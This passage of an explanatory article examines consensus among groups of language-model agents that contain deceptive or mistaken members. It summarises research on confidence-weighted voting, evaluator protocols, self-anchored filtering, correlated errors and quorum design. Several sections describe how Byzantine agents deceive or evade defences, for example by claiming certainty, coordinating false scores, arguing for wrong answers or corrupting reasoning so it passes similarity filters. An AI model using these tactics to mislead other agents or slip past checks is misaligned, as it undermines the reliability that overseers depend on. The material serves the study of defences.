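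For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each has a critical size beyond which unanimity becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not show the limits for current ones.

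The agreement of a thousand agents on a label is compatible with the failure of sixteen agents to agree on a number, because the tasks differed. The agents choosing a label had two options instead of 51, and they answered one after another, so they could not all swap answers at once. They also did not have to recognise that they had agreed and vote to stop. When the label study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, De Marzo told ScienceAlert that it shows a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

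Stronger models can also fail to act. *DPBench* (2026) tested agents on the dining philosophers, the puzzle that inspired Lamport's story, in which each philosopher needs two shared forks to eat. In one setting, five agents took turns without communicating. Groups running Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 12 of 20 runs, and in those runs the agents chose to wait on about 36% of their turns. No philosopher ever held two forks, and none put one down. The task involves sharing resources rather than agreeing on a value, but getting stuck is also a failure of liveness, and it happened without any Byzantine agent.

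None of these tests of stronger models included Byzantine agents, and a strong tendency to follow the majority can give such agents a lot of influence. Suppose 100 honest agents are split evenly between A and B, and ten Byzantine agents always report A. Then m = 10/110, or about 0.09. With β = 3.75, the value whose predictions matched GPT-4 Turbo, the next honest agent picks A with 66% probability. Each honest agent that switches to A increases A's lead, so the group will probably settle on A. Ten Byzantine agents would then have decided the outcome, although the classical bound allows up to 36 in a group of 110.

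## Question-answering groups that contain lying agents

In the number games of the previous section, no number was better than another, so an agent could judge a report only by comparing it with others. An arithmetic question has a right answer, and every agent can work on it independently. Researchers have used this difference to build groups of language-model agents that answer correctly despite lying members, in some tests even when most members start with wrong answers.

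### How checking changes the problem

Suppose 100 agents have to factor 8,051. One agent reports 83 × 97, and the other 99 claim that the number is prime. Anyone who receives the correct report can verify it by multiplying the two numbers, and can then ignore the other 99. The number of liars does not matter, as long as one honest agent finds the factors and its message gets through.

This does not contradict the bound n ≥ 3f + 1. In the three-general problem, Lieutenant 1 has only the others' messages to work out which of them is the traitor. In the factoring problem, an honest agent can check an answer independently by multiplying the factors, so it can reject a false answer without counting how many others support it.

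The bound applies again if several answers pass the check. Suppose a group of delivery robots must all take the same route, and ten routes are acceptable. A Byzantine agent can propose one acceptable route to half the group and another to the rest. Both proposals pass the check, so the robots still need an agreement protocol to settle on one.

Many answers are also harder to check than a multiplication. To judge whether 47 is the answer to an algebra problem, a language model usually has to solve the problem again, so it tends to misjudge the questions it would have answered wrongly itself.

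### Trusting the most confident agent

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, proposed a method called CP-WBFT, short for confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus. It works in three steps:

1. Each agent answers the question, and a probe gives the answer a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own.
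3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Although the name refers to weights, the last step differs from a weighted vote. One agent with a confidence of 0.95 beats six agents with confidences of 0.9, which would easily win a weighted vote.

The probe has two versions. The simpler one prompts the agent to state how confident it is. The other records the model's internal activations while the model writes its answer, averages them, and passes the average to a small classifier. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers they knew to be right or wrong. In tests, it correctly classified 84% to 85% of answers to school mathematics questions and 93% to 95% of answers to safety questions. The safety questions include harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game,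 which a good agent should answer.

The main tests used seven agents, six of which Zheng and colleagues call malicious. The table shows the average share of agents with the right answer before and after the exchange. In a star network, each outer agent communicates only with the central agent.

| Network | Mathematics, stated confidence | Mathematics, internal probe | Safety, stated confidence | Safety, internal probe |
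|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% → 90% | 14% → 100% | 26% → 30% | 14% → 100% |
| Chain | 70% → 81% | 14% → 43% | 31% → 31% | 14% → 43% |
| Star, honest centre | 61% → 100% | 14% → 100% | 21% → 43% | 14% → 100% |
| Star, malicious centre | 67% → 69% | 14% → 29% | 17% → 4% | 14% → 29% |

With the internal probe, the group's final choice was right on every question in every network. The last step picks the most confident answer, so the group could be right even when few agents ended up with the right answer. But that step needs every agent's answer and confidence in one place, so it bypasses the limits that the network places on the rest of the process.

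### Six "malicious" agents that were not lying

Zheng and colleagues conclude that groups of language-model agents can often tolerate a larger share of malicious agents than the classical limit of one third. They first concluded this from pilot tests without confidence probes, in which agents read their neighbours' answers and revised their own. The one honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini, and the six malicious agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. Both models received the same ordinary prompt, so the malicious agents were trying to answer correctly.

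The malicious agents often answered correctly. On the complete network, 63% of the agents, or 4.4 out of seven, had the right answer to the mathematics questions before any exchange. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six malicious agents must have been right at least 57% of the time on average. Since most agents typically started with the right answer, the group did not have to withstand six liars.

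The comparison with "traditional" agents is also uneven, because the language-model groups faced much milder malicious agents. Zheng and colleagues supplied the traditional agents' answers directly, and the starting accuracies match malicious agents that were always wrong. Those groups failed once more than two or three members were malicious, roughly as expected from majority voting.

The safety questions in the pilot provide better evidence that checking helps. On the complete network, the share of agents with an acceptable response rose from 27% to 74%. Good responses spread, although at first only a minority had them, because other agents recognised them as better when they read them. On the star network with a malicious centre, the share rose only from 23% to 34%, because a good response had to pass through a weak agent to reach the others.

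Each of these results comes from only ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model tends to answer them correctly and the weaker one does not. In the tests with the internal probe, the starting accuracy was exactly one in seven, as it would be if the honest agent were always right and the other six always wrong. The probe therefore had to identify the output of a more capable model, which is easier than detecting a capable model that is lying.

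A real Byzantine agent could also defeat either probe. When asked for its confidence, it can claim 1.0. The internal probe is harder to defeat, but someone trustworthy must run it inside every agent's model, and an attacker who runs an agent on their own computer can report any activations they like.

### Separate evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which separate agents answer questions and assess the answers. Worker agents answer a question independently, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, including logical consistency and agreement with known facts. The evaluators then exchange scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation and select the answer with the highest combined score.

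DecentLLMs was designed to avoid protocols in which a leader proposes one answer and the others vote on it. In those protocols, a Byzantine leader can waste a round, and a mediocre answer can pass if enough voters have worse ones. In a simulated worst case with one Byzantine leader after another, the delay in two such protocols grew with the number of Byzantine agents, while DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many there were.

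DecentLLMs combines the evaluators' score lists by taking their geometric median. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a geometric mean, but a geometric mean would be a poor choice. The geometric mean of 100, 90 and 0 is 0, so one lying evaluator could veto any answer by scoring it 0.

On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for a protocol that requires two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that requires a majority. Jo and Park calculated the scores for the two voting protocols without running them, by assuming that the leader would propose the worst answer that could still pass. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best or fifth-best answer. The result therefore means that the answer the evaluators ranked first was right more often than the ones they ranked fourth and fifth.

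The evaluators were also much stronger than the workers. They included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, while the workers ran open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Jo and Park do not report how many questions the evaluators would have answered correctly on their own, so it is unclear how much the workers contributed.

One example shows how unreliable the scores were. Eight honest evaluators judged answers from ten workers, one of which was Byzantine. One correct answer received 100 out of 100 from one evaluator and 19 from another. GPT-4o gave 94 to a wrong answer and 82 to the correct answer that won. Jo and Park acknowledge that the scoring needs improvement.

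Jo and Park then added Byzantine evaluators that gave full marks to the Byzantine worker and zero to everyone else. The group still chose a correct answer with six of these evaluators, but with seven it chose the Byzantine worker's answer. Jo and Park treat seven as beyond the limit, although the eight honest evaluators were still a majority.

An ordinary median of the total scores would have withstood the seventh Byzantine evaluator. With eight honest scores and seven zeros, the median for the winning answer is its lowest honest score, 66. With seven full marks instead of zeros, the median for the Byzantine worker's answer is its highest honest score, 39. The geometric median of the five separate criterion scores can fall outside the range of the honest totals. It probably failed because honest evaluators spread their marks differently over the five criteria, while the Byzantine ones all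 report the same point and so pull the result in one direction.

### Each receiver judges for itself

Lee and colleagues removed both self-reported confidence and separate evaluators. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent judges what its neighbours send. At the start, every agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. The following steps then repeat, six times in the tests:

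1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent scores every answer it receives. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem itself, compare its result with the proposed answer, and output a number.
3. Among the answers that it scored below its own, the agent discards the f lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
4. The agent reads the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own answer. The prompt tells it to prefer high scores but to keep its current answer if it believes that answer is correct.

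Suppose f = 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Four of these are below 0.8, so it discards the lowest three and reads the other three. It never discards an answer that it scores at least as highly as its own. W-MSR removes extremes on both sides because a number can be too high or too low, but there is no reason to discard an answer for being too good.

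A liar gains nothing by claiming to be certain, because no agent uses another's stated confidence. The drawback is that seven agents make 91 model calls per question over six rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent answered once.

### A liar that claims to be certain

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with the version of CP-WBFT that relies on stated confidence. Most groups had four agents with a strong model, two with a weak model and one liar. The liar sent an answer that a weak model had given to a different question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents, including liars, on the complete network.

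| Questions | Liars | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (30 questions) | 1 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| MATH, level 4 (100 problems) | 1 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 | 3 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

On the commonsense questions, a single liar therefore lowered the group's score by 54.7 percentage points under CP-WBFT and did not lower it under SAC. The score fell because, under CP-WBFT's rules, any honest agent on a complete network with a confidence below 1.0 adopts the liar's answer in one step. A plain majority vote would have done better, since one liar in a group of seven has only one vote.

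In the last row, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of 2026, answered competition mathematics questions alongside three liars. The honest agents answered every question correctly before exchanging anything. Their own accuracy then fell to 10% under CP-WBFT and 93% under SAC. SAC prevented most of the loss, but the agents would have stayed at 100% if they had ignored one another. A majority vote on the first answers would also have been right every time, because four of the seven agents started with the right answer.

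SAC is more useful when agents have something to learn from one another. On MATH-500, the weak agents improved from 42% to 55% and the strong ones from 68% to 72%, despite the liar. On the level 4 problems, the weak agents rose from 26% to 34%, but the strong ones fell from 81% to 78%.

### What the guarantee covers

Lee and colleagues' SAC requires an (f + 1)-robust network, whereas W-MSR requires (2f + 1)-robustness against deviants that may equivocate. For f = 3, seven fully connected agents are enough for SAC, but W-MSR needs at least thirteen. SAC's guarantees are weaker, however, because Lee and colleagues do not prove that honest agents reach the same answer or the right one.

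If at most f of an agent's neighbours are Byzantine, every answer that survives the filter provably has a score at least as high as the lowest score the receiver gives to any reliable agent. This does not guarantee that the answer is true. Suppose a receiver scores a false answer 0.9, its own answer 0.8 and a reliable agent's correct answer 0.7. The false answer survives, and the guarantee still holds because 0.9 is more than 0.7.

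The statement can also fail if the receiver gives its own answer a low score. Suppose a weak agent scores its own answer 0.1, a liar's answer 0.2 and every reliable agent's answer 0.9. No answer scored below its own, so it discards nothing, and the liar's answer survives with a score far below 0.9. The harm may be small, since the agent also sees the higher scores when it revises. But the proof holds only for reliable receivers, and weak agents need protection most.

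Even if every agent in an (f + 1)-robust network drops up to f incoming links, information from at least one agent, called a root, can still reach all the others. Lee and colleagues infer from this that the reliable agents stay connected to one another, but this does not follow, because the root, or an agent that passes its information on, may be Byzantine.

The earlier network with two groups of five agents and an eleventh agent, Z, shows how this can happen. It is 2-robust, so it meets the condition for f = 1. Suppose Z is the only Byzantine agent. If each honest agent discards the answer of its one partner in the opposite group, the groups can learn about each other's answers only through Z, which controls what it passes on.

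Lee and colleagues count honest agents that give wrong answers as Byzantine, so f must cover them as well as liars, and the number of Byzantine agents depends on how hard the question is. On the level 4 problems, strong agents were initially wrong about 19% of the time and weak ones about 74%. If their errors were independent, more than three of the seven agents, counting the liar, would be wrong on nearly 40% of the questions, violating the assumption that f = 3. The guarantee is therefore least likely to apply to difficult questions, where agents most need help.

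Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of adversary, only groups of seven or nine agents, and only questions that take a single reply. They also warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its own wrong answer. Several agents with the same model may make that mistake together.

The adversary they chose was easy to catch because it answered a different question, and such an answer usually looks wrong to anyone who attempts the right question. Ju and colleagues found that a group member trained to persuade remained effective even when the honest agents used existing Byzantine defences.

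### One deceptive member in a mixture of models

Some systems are deliberately designed so that the deciding agent cannot check the answers it receives. In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question, a second layer of models reads and improves those answers, and a final model, the aggregator, writes the response. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a mixture with two layers of three models each, followed by one aggregator.

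The main task was a multiple-choice question about a long passage. The aggregator could not see the passage, and each of the other six models saw only part of it. The honest models also had the right answer and argued for it without naming it. A deceptive model argued for a wrong answer and against the right one.

The aggregator answered 37.9% of the questions correctly without any information from the other models. With six honest models it reached 92.8%, but one deceptive model in the second layer reduced this to 44.3%. The aggregator also received honest arguments, but it could not look up which side was right.

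A deceptive model did less harm when the other models all had the full passage. With Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator, one deceptive model reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. The aggregator still could not see the passage, but the honest models gave it overlapping accounts. This resembles the redundancy that Gupta and Vaidya require, where the honest agents must hold enough common information to make up for the liars.

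Wolf and colleagues also measured how much of the damage came from the lie and how much from the loss of one honest contribution. When they removed the deceptive model's text, the group also lost that model's part of the passage, but accuracy still rose by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the aggregator and the kind of deception.

The aggregator did somewhat better on open-ended questions, where it could form its own view, but it gained nothing from the group when one member was deceptive. Judges preferred Llama 3.1 70B's answers to GPT-4's 38.1% of the time when it worked alone, 49.2% with help from six honest models, and 37.9% when one of the six was deceptive.

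Wolf and colleagues then tested four defences on the passage questions. They drew partly on the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated votes with random draws to weaken powerful families.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The aggregator reads all three texts from the second layer | 44% |
| Cluster and prompt | Software sorts the texts into two groups by similarity and tells the aggregator which is which | 55% |
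| Dropout and vote | The aggregator answers once for every possible selection of texts, and the majority wins | 61% |
| Dropout and cluster | The same, but software discards the smaller of two groups of similar answers before a final response | 80% |
| Cluster and filter | Software discards the smaller of two groups of texts | 82% |

The best defence assumes that the odd one out is the liar, without establishing who is telling the truth. If two of the three models were deceptive, it would probably discard the honest one. Even when all three are honest, it discards one of their texts, because it splits the three texts into two groups and removes the one left alone. An aggregator that cannot check the texts must again rely on the majority, so most of the texts it reads have to be honest.

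### When no answer can be checked

Suppose seven agents must decide whether a hospital should spend its budget on a few very sick patients or on many with milder conditions. They can check the costs and survival rates, but not how much weight to give the sickest, because informed and honest agents may disagree about that.

On a question of value, CP-WBFT would favour whichever side was more certain, although certainty is not evidence here. The internal probe does not help either, because its classifier learns from examples that someone has labelled right or wrong and would therefore learn the labellers' opinions.

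SAC would have each agent score the others' views against its own. Suppose four agents favour the sickest patients, three favour the larger group, and each gives low scores to the opposing view. With f = 3, each agent discards the three views it scored lowest, so the four keep no opposing views and each of the three keeps only one. The filter therefore removes honest disagreement, while a Byzantine agent that repeats the receiver's opinion gets a high score and passes.

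Looking for unusual reasoning instead of unusual conclusions has a similar problem. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026), agents judged scientific claims and explained their verdicts. Attackers gave the same verdict as the honest agents but corrupted the reasoning. A filter mapped each explanation to a point, with similar texts close together, and accepted the explanations within 0.65 radians of a central one.

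The honest explanations varied too much for this to work. Half of them lay more than 0.53 radians from the honest centre, and a tenth lay more than 0.99 away. The attackers' explanations typically lay between 0.58 and 0.85 away, and 90% of the better-disguised ones passed the filter. Attackers could hide within the normal differences between honest agents, as with the small shifts that Baruch and colleagues used against model training.

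Xu and colleagues had more success with a filter that compared wording. When set to wrongly reject 5% of honest explanations, it caught between 38% and 80% of attacks, while the filter that compared meaning caught at most 8%. They also found that a stricter output format reduced the variation between honest explanations twentyfold, which made attacks stand out. A strict format suits reports that cite evidence and reach a verdict, but on questions of value it may leave honest agents little room to give the reasons on which they differ.

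Voting remains possible, but Byzantine agents have the most influence when honest agents are divided. Xu and colleagues found an example in their own protocol. Five honest agents judged the evidence for a claim insufficient, and three judged that it supported the claim. Two Byzantine agents voted with the three, and the protocol's tie-break rule favoured "support", so it issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's view. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote, but a third Byzantine agent would have supplied that lead.

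A group can still leave less to a vote by checking the claims that can be verified. In the hospital example, agents can check the survival rates, the arithmetic and whether each plan stays within the budget, and reject any proposal that fails. A Byzantine agent then cannot win support with false figures. It can still argue for either group of patients, and the other agents cannot tell from its message whether it is Byzantine or an honest agent with the same view.

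## Agents that follow the rules and are wrong together

An agent can also support a harmful plan without lying, breaking a rule or falling under an attacker's control. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an operator wants to change a cloud system so that a read-only account on the live service can also alter it. Several AI agents, called validators, review the request, the relevant policy and the evidence. Each one proves its identity, signs a single vote, sends the same vote to everyone and answers on time. A quorum approves the change and it takes effect, but the validators that approved it missed that it crosses a boundary meant to keep the account away from the system's controls.

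Every validator in this scenario is honest but mistaken. There are no Byzantine agents, so the group is within any bound on f. He and Yu call such a mistaken vote an epistemic fault. If the mistakes are scattered, with some agents rejecting good changes and others abstaining, the group mainly loses liveness. If many agents approve the same harmful change, the group adopts it with valid signatures.

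### What votes alone cannot establish

He and Yu use a single counterexample, a quorum of honest but mistaken validators, to prove that agreement does not imply a correct decision.

A different way of counting the votes does not solve the problem. Any useful rule must accept some pattern of votes, such as nine approvals from thirteen agents. That pattern can arise when the change is safe and nine agents rightly approve it, or when the change is harmful and the same nine wrongly approve it. A rule that depends only on who voted and how must give the same result both times. It can guarantee correct decisions only with a further assumption, and He and Yu list four that would do:

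- a program that always determines correctly whether a change is valid
- a trusted verifier
- independent evidence that the change is valid
- a limit on how many honest agents wrongly approve the same change

Adding more copies of one model does not remove the need for such an assumption. Suppose that there are enough copies to form a quorum, and that 1% of harmful requests contain something that makes every copy approve. The group then approves at least 1% of harmful requests, however many copies it has. Extra copies can cancel out each copy's random errors, but they cannot reduce the risk below the probability of the shared failure.

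### Choosing the quorum

He and Yu work out what a quorum can guarantee if the designer can limit shared mistakes. Let e be the largest number of honest agents that wrongly approve the same harmful change. Let u be the largest number of honest agents whose support a good change may lose because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. The quorum q must then meet three conditions:

- A harmful change can collect at most f Byzantine votes and e honest ones. To stop it, q must be greater than f + e.
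- A good change can count on the votes of n − f − u agents, because the Byzantine agents may refuse to vote. To let it pass, q must be at most n − f − u.
- Any two quorums must share an honest agent, as in ordinary quorum protocols, so 2q must be greater than n + f.

These match the conditions in the paper. If e and u are both zero and n = 3f + 1, the only q that satisfies them is the usual 2f + 1.

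Suppose thirteen agents have f = 2, e = 4 and u = 2. The first condition requires at least seven votes, the second allows at most nine, and the third requires at least eight. The designer can therefore choose a quorum of eight or nine. Nine is safer because it stops a harmful change even if six honest agents wrongly approve it, while eight tolerates at most five wrong approvals.

If all eleven honest agents have the same blind spot, then e = 11 and the quorum would have to be larger than 2 + 11 = 13. That is more votes than there are agents, so even a unanimous vote would not protect the group.

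A mistaken honest agent is still less dangerous than a Byzantine one because it votes only once, so it cannot help two conflicting decisions pass. If the designer counted the four mistaken agents as Byzantine, the classical bound would require 3 × (2 + 4) + 1 = 19 agents, but the three conditions above can be met with eleven agents and a quorum of seven.

The values of e and u are hard to know. The bound f covers anything the Byzantine agents might do, but e and u are statistical estimates that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. He and Yu propose testing the group on cases with known answers, repeating the tests about every 30 days, and starting again whenever a model, a tool or a source of evidence changes. They have not done this with real agents, and they illustrate the calculation with invented figures for seven agents and f = 1. If all seven are copies of one model, e = 5 and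 u = 2, and no quorum works. If they come from three model families, e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five works.

Tests of this kind cannot easily establish that a shared failure is very rare. If a group stays within its limit e on 500 harmful test cases, the true rate of exceeding it could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without a failure. Aviation engineers met the same problem, and Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures where software has to be extremely reliable. An attacker makes the problem worse by searching for the rare cases that the tests missed.

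### What a small shared cause does

Suppose that all thirteen agents are honest and each wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, five or more agents err together on about 0.03% of harmful requests, or one in 3,500, so a limit of e = 4 nearly always holds.

Now suppose that one percentage point of each agent's 5% comes from a cause that affects all thirteen, such as a misleading sentence in the policy. Five or more agents now err together on at least 1% of harmful requests, about 35 times as often as before. This is a common-mode failure, in which one hidden cause makes many agents fail in the same way. Each agent still errs 5% of the time, so testing the agents one by one would not reveal the difference. When the shared cause is present, all thirteen approve, so even requiring a unanimous vote would not block the request.

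This can happen even when the agents' errors are not strongly correlated. In this example, the correlation between any two agents' errors is only about 0.19. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, a theoretical paper by Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), uses a similar model, in which all the agents are right or wrong together with probability ρ and err independently otherwise. The whole group errs together at a rate of at least ρ times the error rate of one agent. With ρ = 0.2 and an error rate of 5%, that minimum is again 1%.

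### Programs written separately that fail together

The case for N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on the output, assumes that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version was run through a million automated tests. Many versions failed on the same inputs. The paper rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular program, in a conclusion quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle.

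Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed the experiment, and that it examined only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. Voting can still reduce errors when failures are correlated, but by less than if they were independent.

Programmers do not have to copy one another to make the same mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee had explained this with a model in which some inputs are difficult for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the model to a pair of AI systems, one that writes software and one that checks it. If b(x) and t(x) are the probabilities that each fails on input x, and each fails independently once x is fixed, then

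P(both fail) = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over all inputs and the covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both.

For example, suppose two programs each fail on 1% of easy inputs and 41% of hard ones, and 10% of inputs are hard. Each program fails 5% of the time overall. If all inputs were equally difficult, both would fail on 0.25% of them. Instead, both fail on about 1.7%, nearly seven times as often, almost entirely because of the hard inputs.

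The same formula shows how diversity could help. Littlewood and Miller found that versions built by deliberately different methods can, in principle, do better than versions that fail independently. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. One program fails on 9% of the first kind and 1% of the second, and the other has the reverse rates. Each fails 5% of the time, but they fail together on only 0.09% of inputs. However, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

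*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. It used the original specification and collected 48 programs from agents that differed in their software, model or programming language. On a million random inputs, a single program failed an average of 387 times. Groups of three programs that voted failed an average of 131 times, a reduction of two thirds, and 11,844 of these groups never failed.

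This is a useful gain, but much smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently. If each program failed independently on 387 inputs in a million, two or more of three programs would fail together on fewer than one input in a million. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to particularly difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and using a different model or programming language does not make an ambiguous requirement clearer.

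### How often language models make the same mistakes

A quorum is most at risk when agents choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. They first compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would have agreed 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

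Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two models may choose a popular misconception even if they have nothing else in common. But the effect on a group's vote is the same whether the agents inherited the same error or arrived at it independently.

In the larger set, two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and two with the same base architecture did so about 8 points more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing weak agents with strong ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

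The same problem affects models that evaluate other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Separate evaluators, like those in DecentLLMs, are not an independent check if they make the same mistakes as the workers.

### Pairs do not reveal what a large group will do

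Most studies compare models two at a time, but a committee fails when many agents err at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that pairwise comparisons cannot determine how often that happens. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of them, as if their errors were independent. Two different patterns of error fit these figures. If the number of wrong agents is always one or three, all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, but if it is always zero or two, they are never all wrong together.

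Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A calculation from all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. A simpler calculation, using one average correlation, matched the observed rate for two models, but the gap grew steadily as more models were included. For all 67, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted one. A common cause that occasionally makes every model fail would produce this pattern.

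The evidence for that cause comes from only 17 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. Errors in the answer key could also explain some of the 17. A test on difficult programming tasks gave a similar result, with all 18 models failing on 5 of 63 tasks, but that is even fewer cases.

The form of the question also affects how often all the models are wrong. Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without a list of possible answers. At least one model was right on every question when they had the list, but all of them were wrong on ten questions when they didn't. If many models choose from a short list, at least one will probably pick the right answer, if only by luck.

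A vote to approve or reject a change has only two options, so a few agents will probably vote correctly even when most share a misconception. The wrong votes can still reach a quorum, because a quorum does not require every vote. When all models fail on an open-ended question, they may give many different wrong answers, none of which reaches a quorum. The share of questions on which every model fails is therefore a warning sign of common causes, but not an estimate of e.

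### Committees that approve or reject

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes of the kind a validator casts. The 28 models in the study had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. The correct verdict was known in every case.

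Their model gives each agent a hidden score for each case,

Z = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) ε,

where W is the same for all agents, ε is each agent's own random variation, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' scores. The agent approves if its score is below a certain level. When one model voted several times on the same case, the median correlation was 1.00, so the repeated votes were almost copies. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. These numbers are higher than correlations between right and wrong answers would be. In Chen's mathematics test, for example, the average was 0.78 for hidden scores and 0.53 for right and wrong answers.

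In a very large committee, the individual variations cancel out, but W remains. A majority is then wrong whenever W alone is large enough to make more than half the agents err. If one agent is right with probability p, where p is above one half, this happens with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(z) is again the share of a normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With ρ = 0.6, agents that are each wrong 20% of the time form a majority that is wrong 14% of the time, however many there are. Agents that are each wrong 5% of the time form a majority that is wrong about 1.7% of the time. If the errors were independent, both rates would fall towards zero. The formula assumes that shared influences follow a normal distribution, and Chen's results suggest that this can underestimate how often large groups fail together.

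A designer can partly compensate by changing the number of approvals required. Li and Hai estimated each committee's error rates and correlations on half of the cases, chose the best threshold, and tested it on the other half. They scored the decisions by counting wrong approvals and wrong rejections, weighted by severity.

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
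| Costs and error rates, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Costs, error rates and measured correlations | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from accounting for the costs and individual error rates. The measured correlations added a smaller gain, although they changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. This evaluation measures average loss, but a designer who needs a bound on e cares about the rare cases in which many agents fail.

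Li and Hai show that correlated errors can also make unanimous approval weaker evidence of quality than approval with some dissent. Suppose agents make mostly separate mistakes on good proposals but share a blind spot for certain bad ones. A good proposal will then usually attract a few mistaken objections, while a bad one in the blind spot attracts none.

### Thirty estimates worth less than two

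Averaging has the same weakness as voting. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 models on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The models gave about 2.5 million answers before any discussion. The study measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of one.

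If N errors all have the same variance and any two have the correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.10 independent ones, and thirty from different models about 1.65. Since the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows, even an unlimited number of answers from different models would be worth only about 1.69.

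Using a team of thirty copies instead of a single agent reduced error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been independent, with no shared bias on any question. The copies' answers varied independently around their model's usual answer to a question. Averaging removed that variation, but the usual answer was often wrong by a large factor.

Discussion made the agents agree without correcting this error. After three rounds, the spread of answers within teams of five had fallen by 93%, while the error common to each model's answers had hardly changed. Raising the temperature of four models made their answers vary more, but changed the error of a team of ten by about 1% at most.

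These models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and worked without extended reasoning, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. The experiment also does not show why the errors coincide, which could be due to similar training text or the way the questions were written. Errors in the answer key probably explain little, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answers changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

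### What mixing models achieves

Mixing different models helps in some tests, particularly when the members are about equally good.

| Mixture | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
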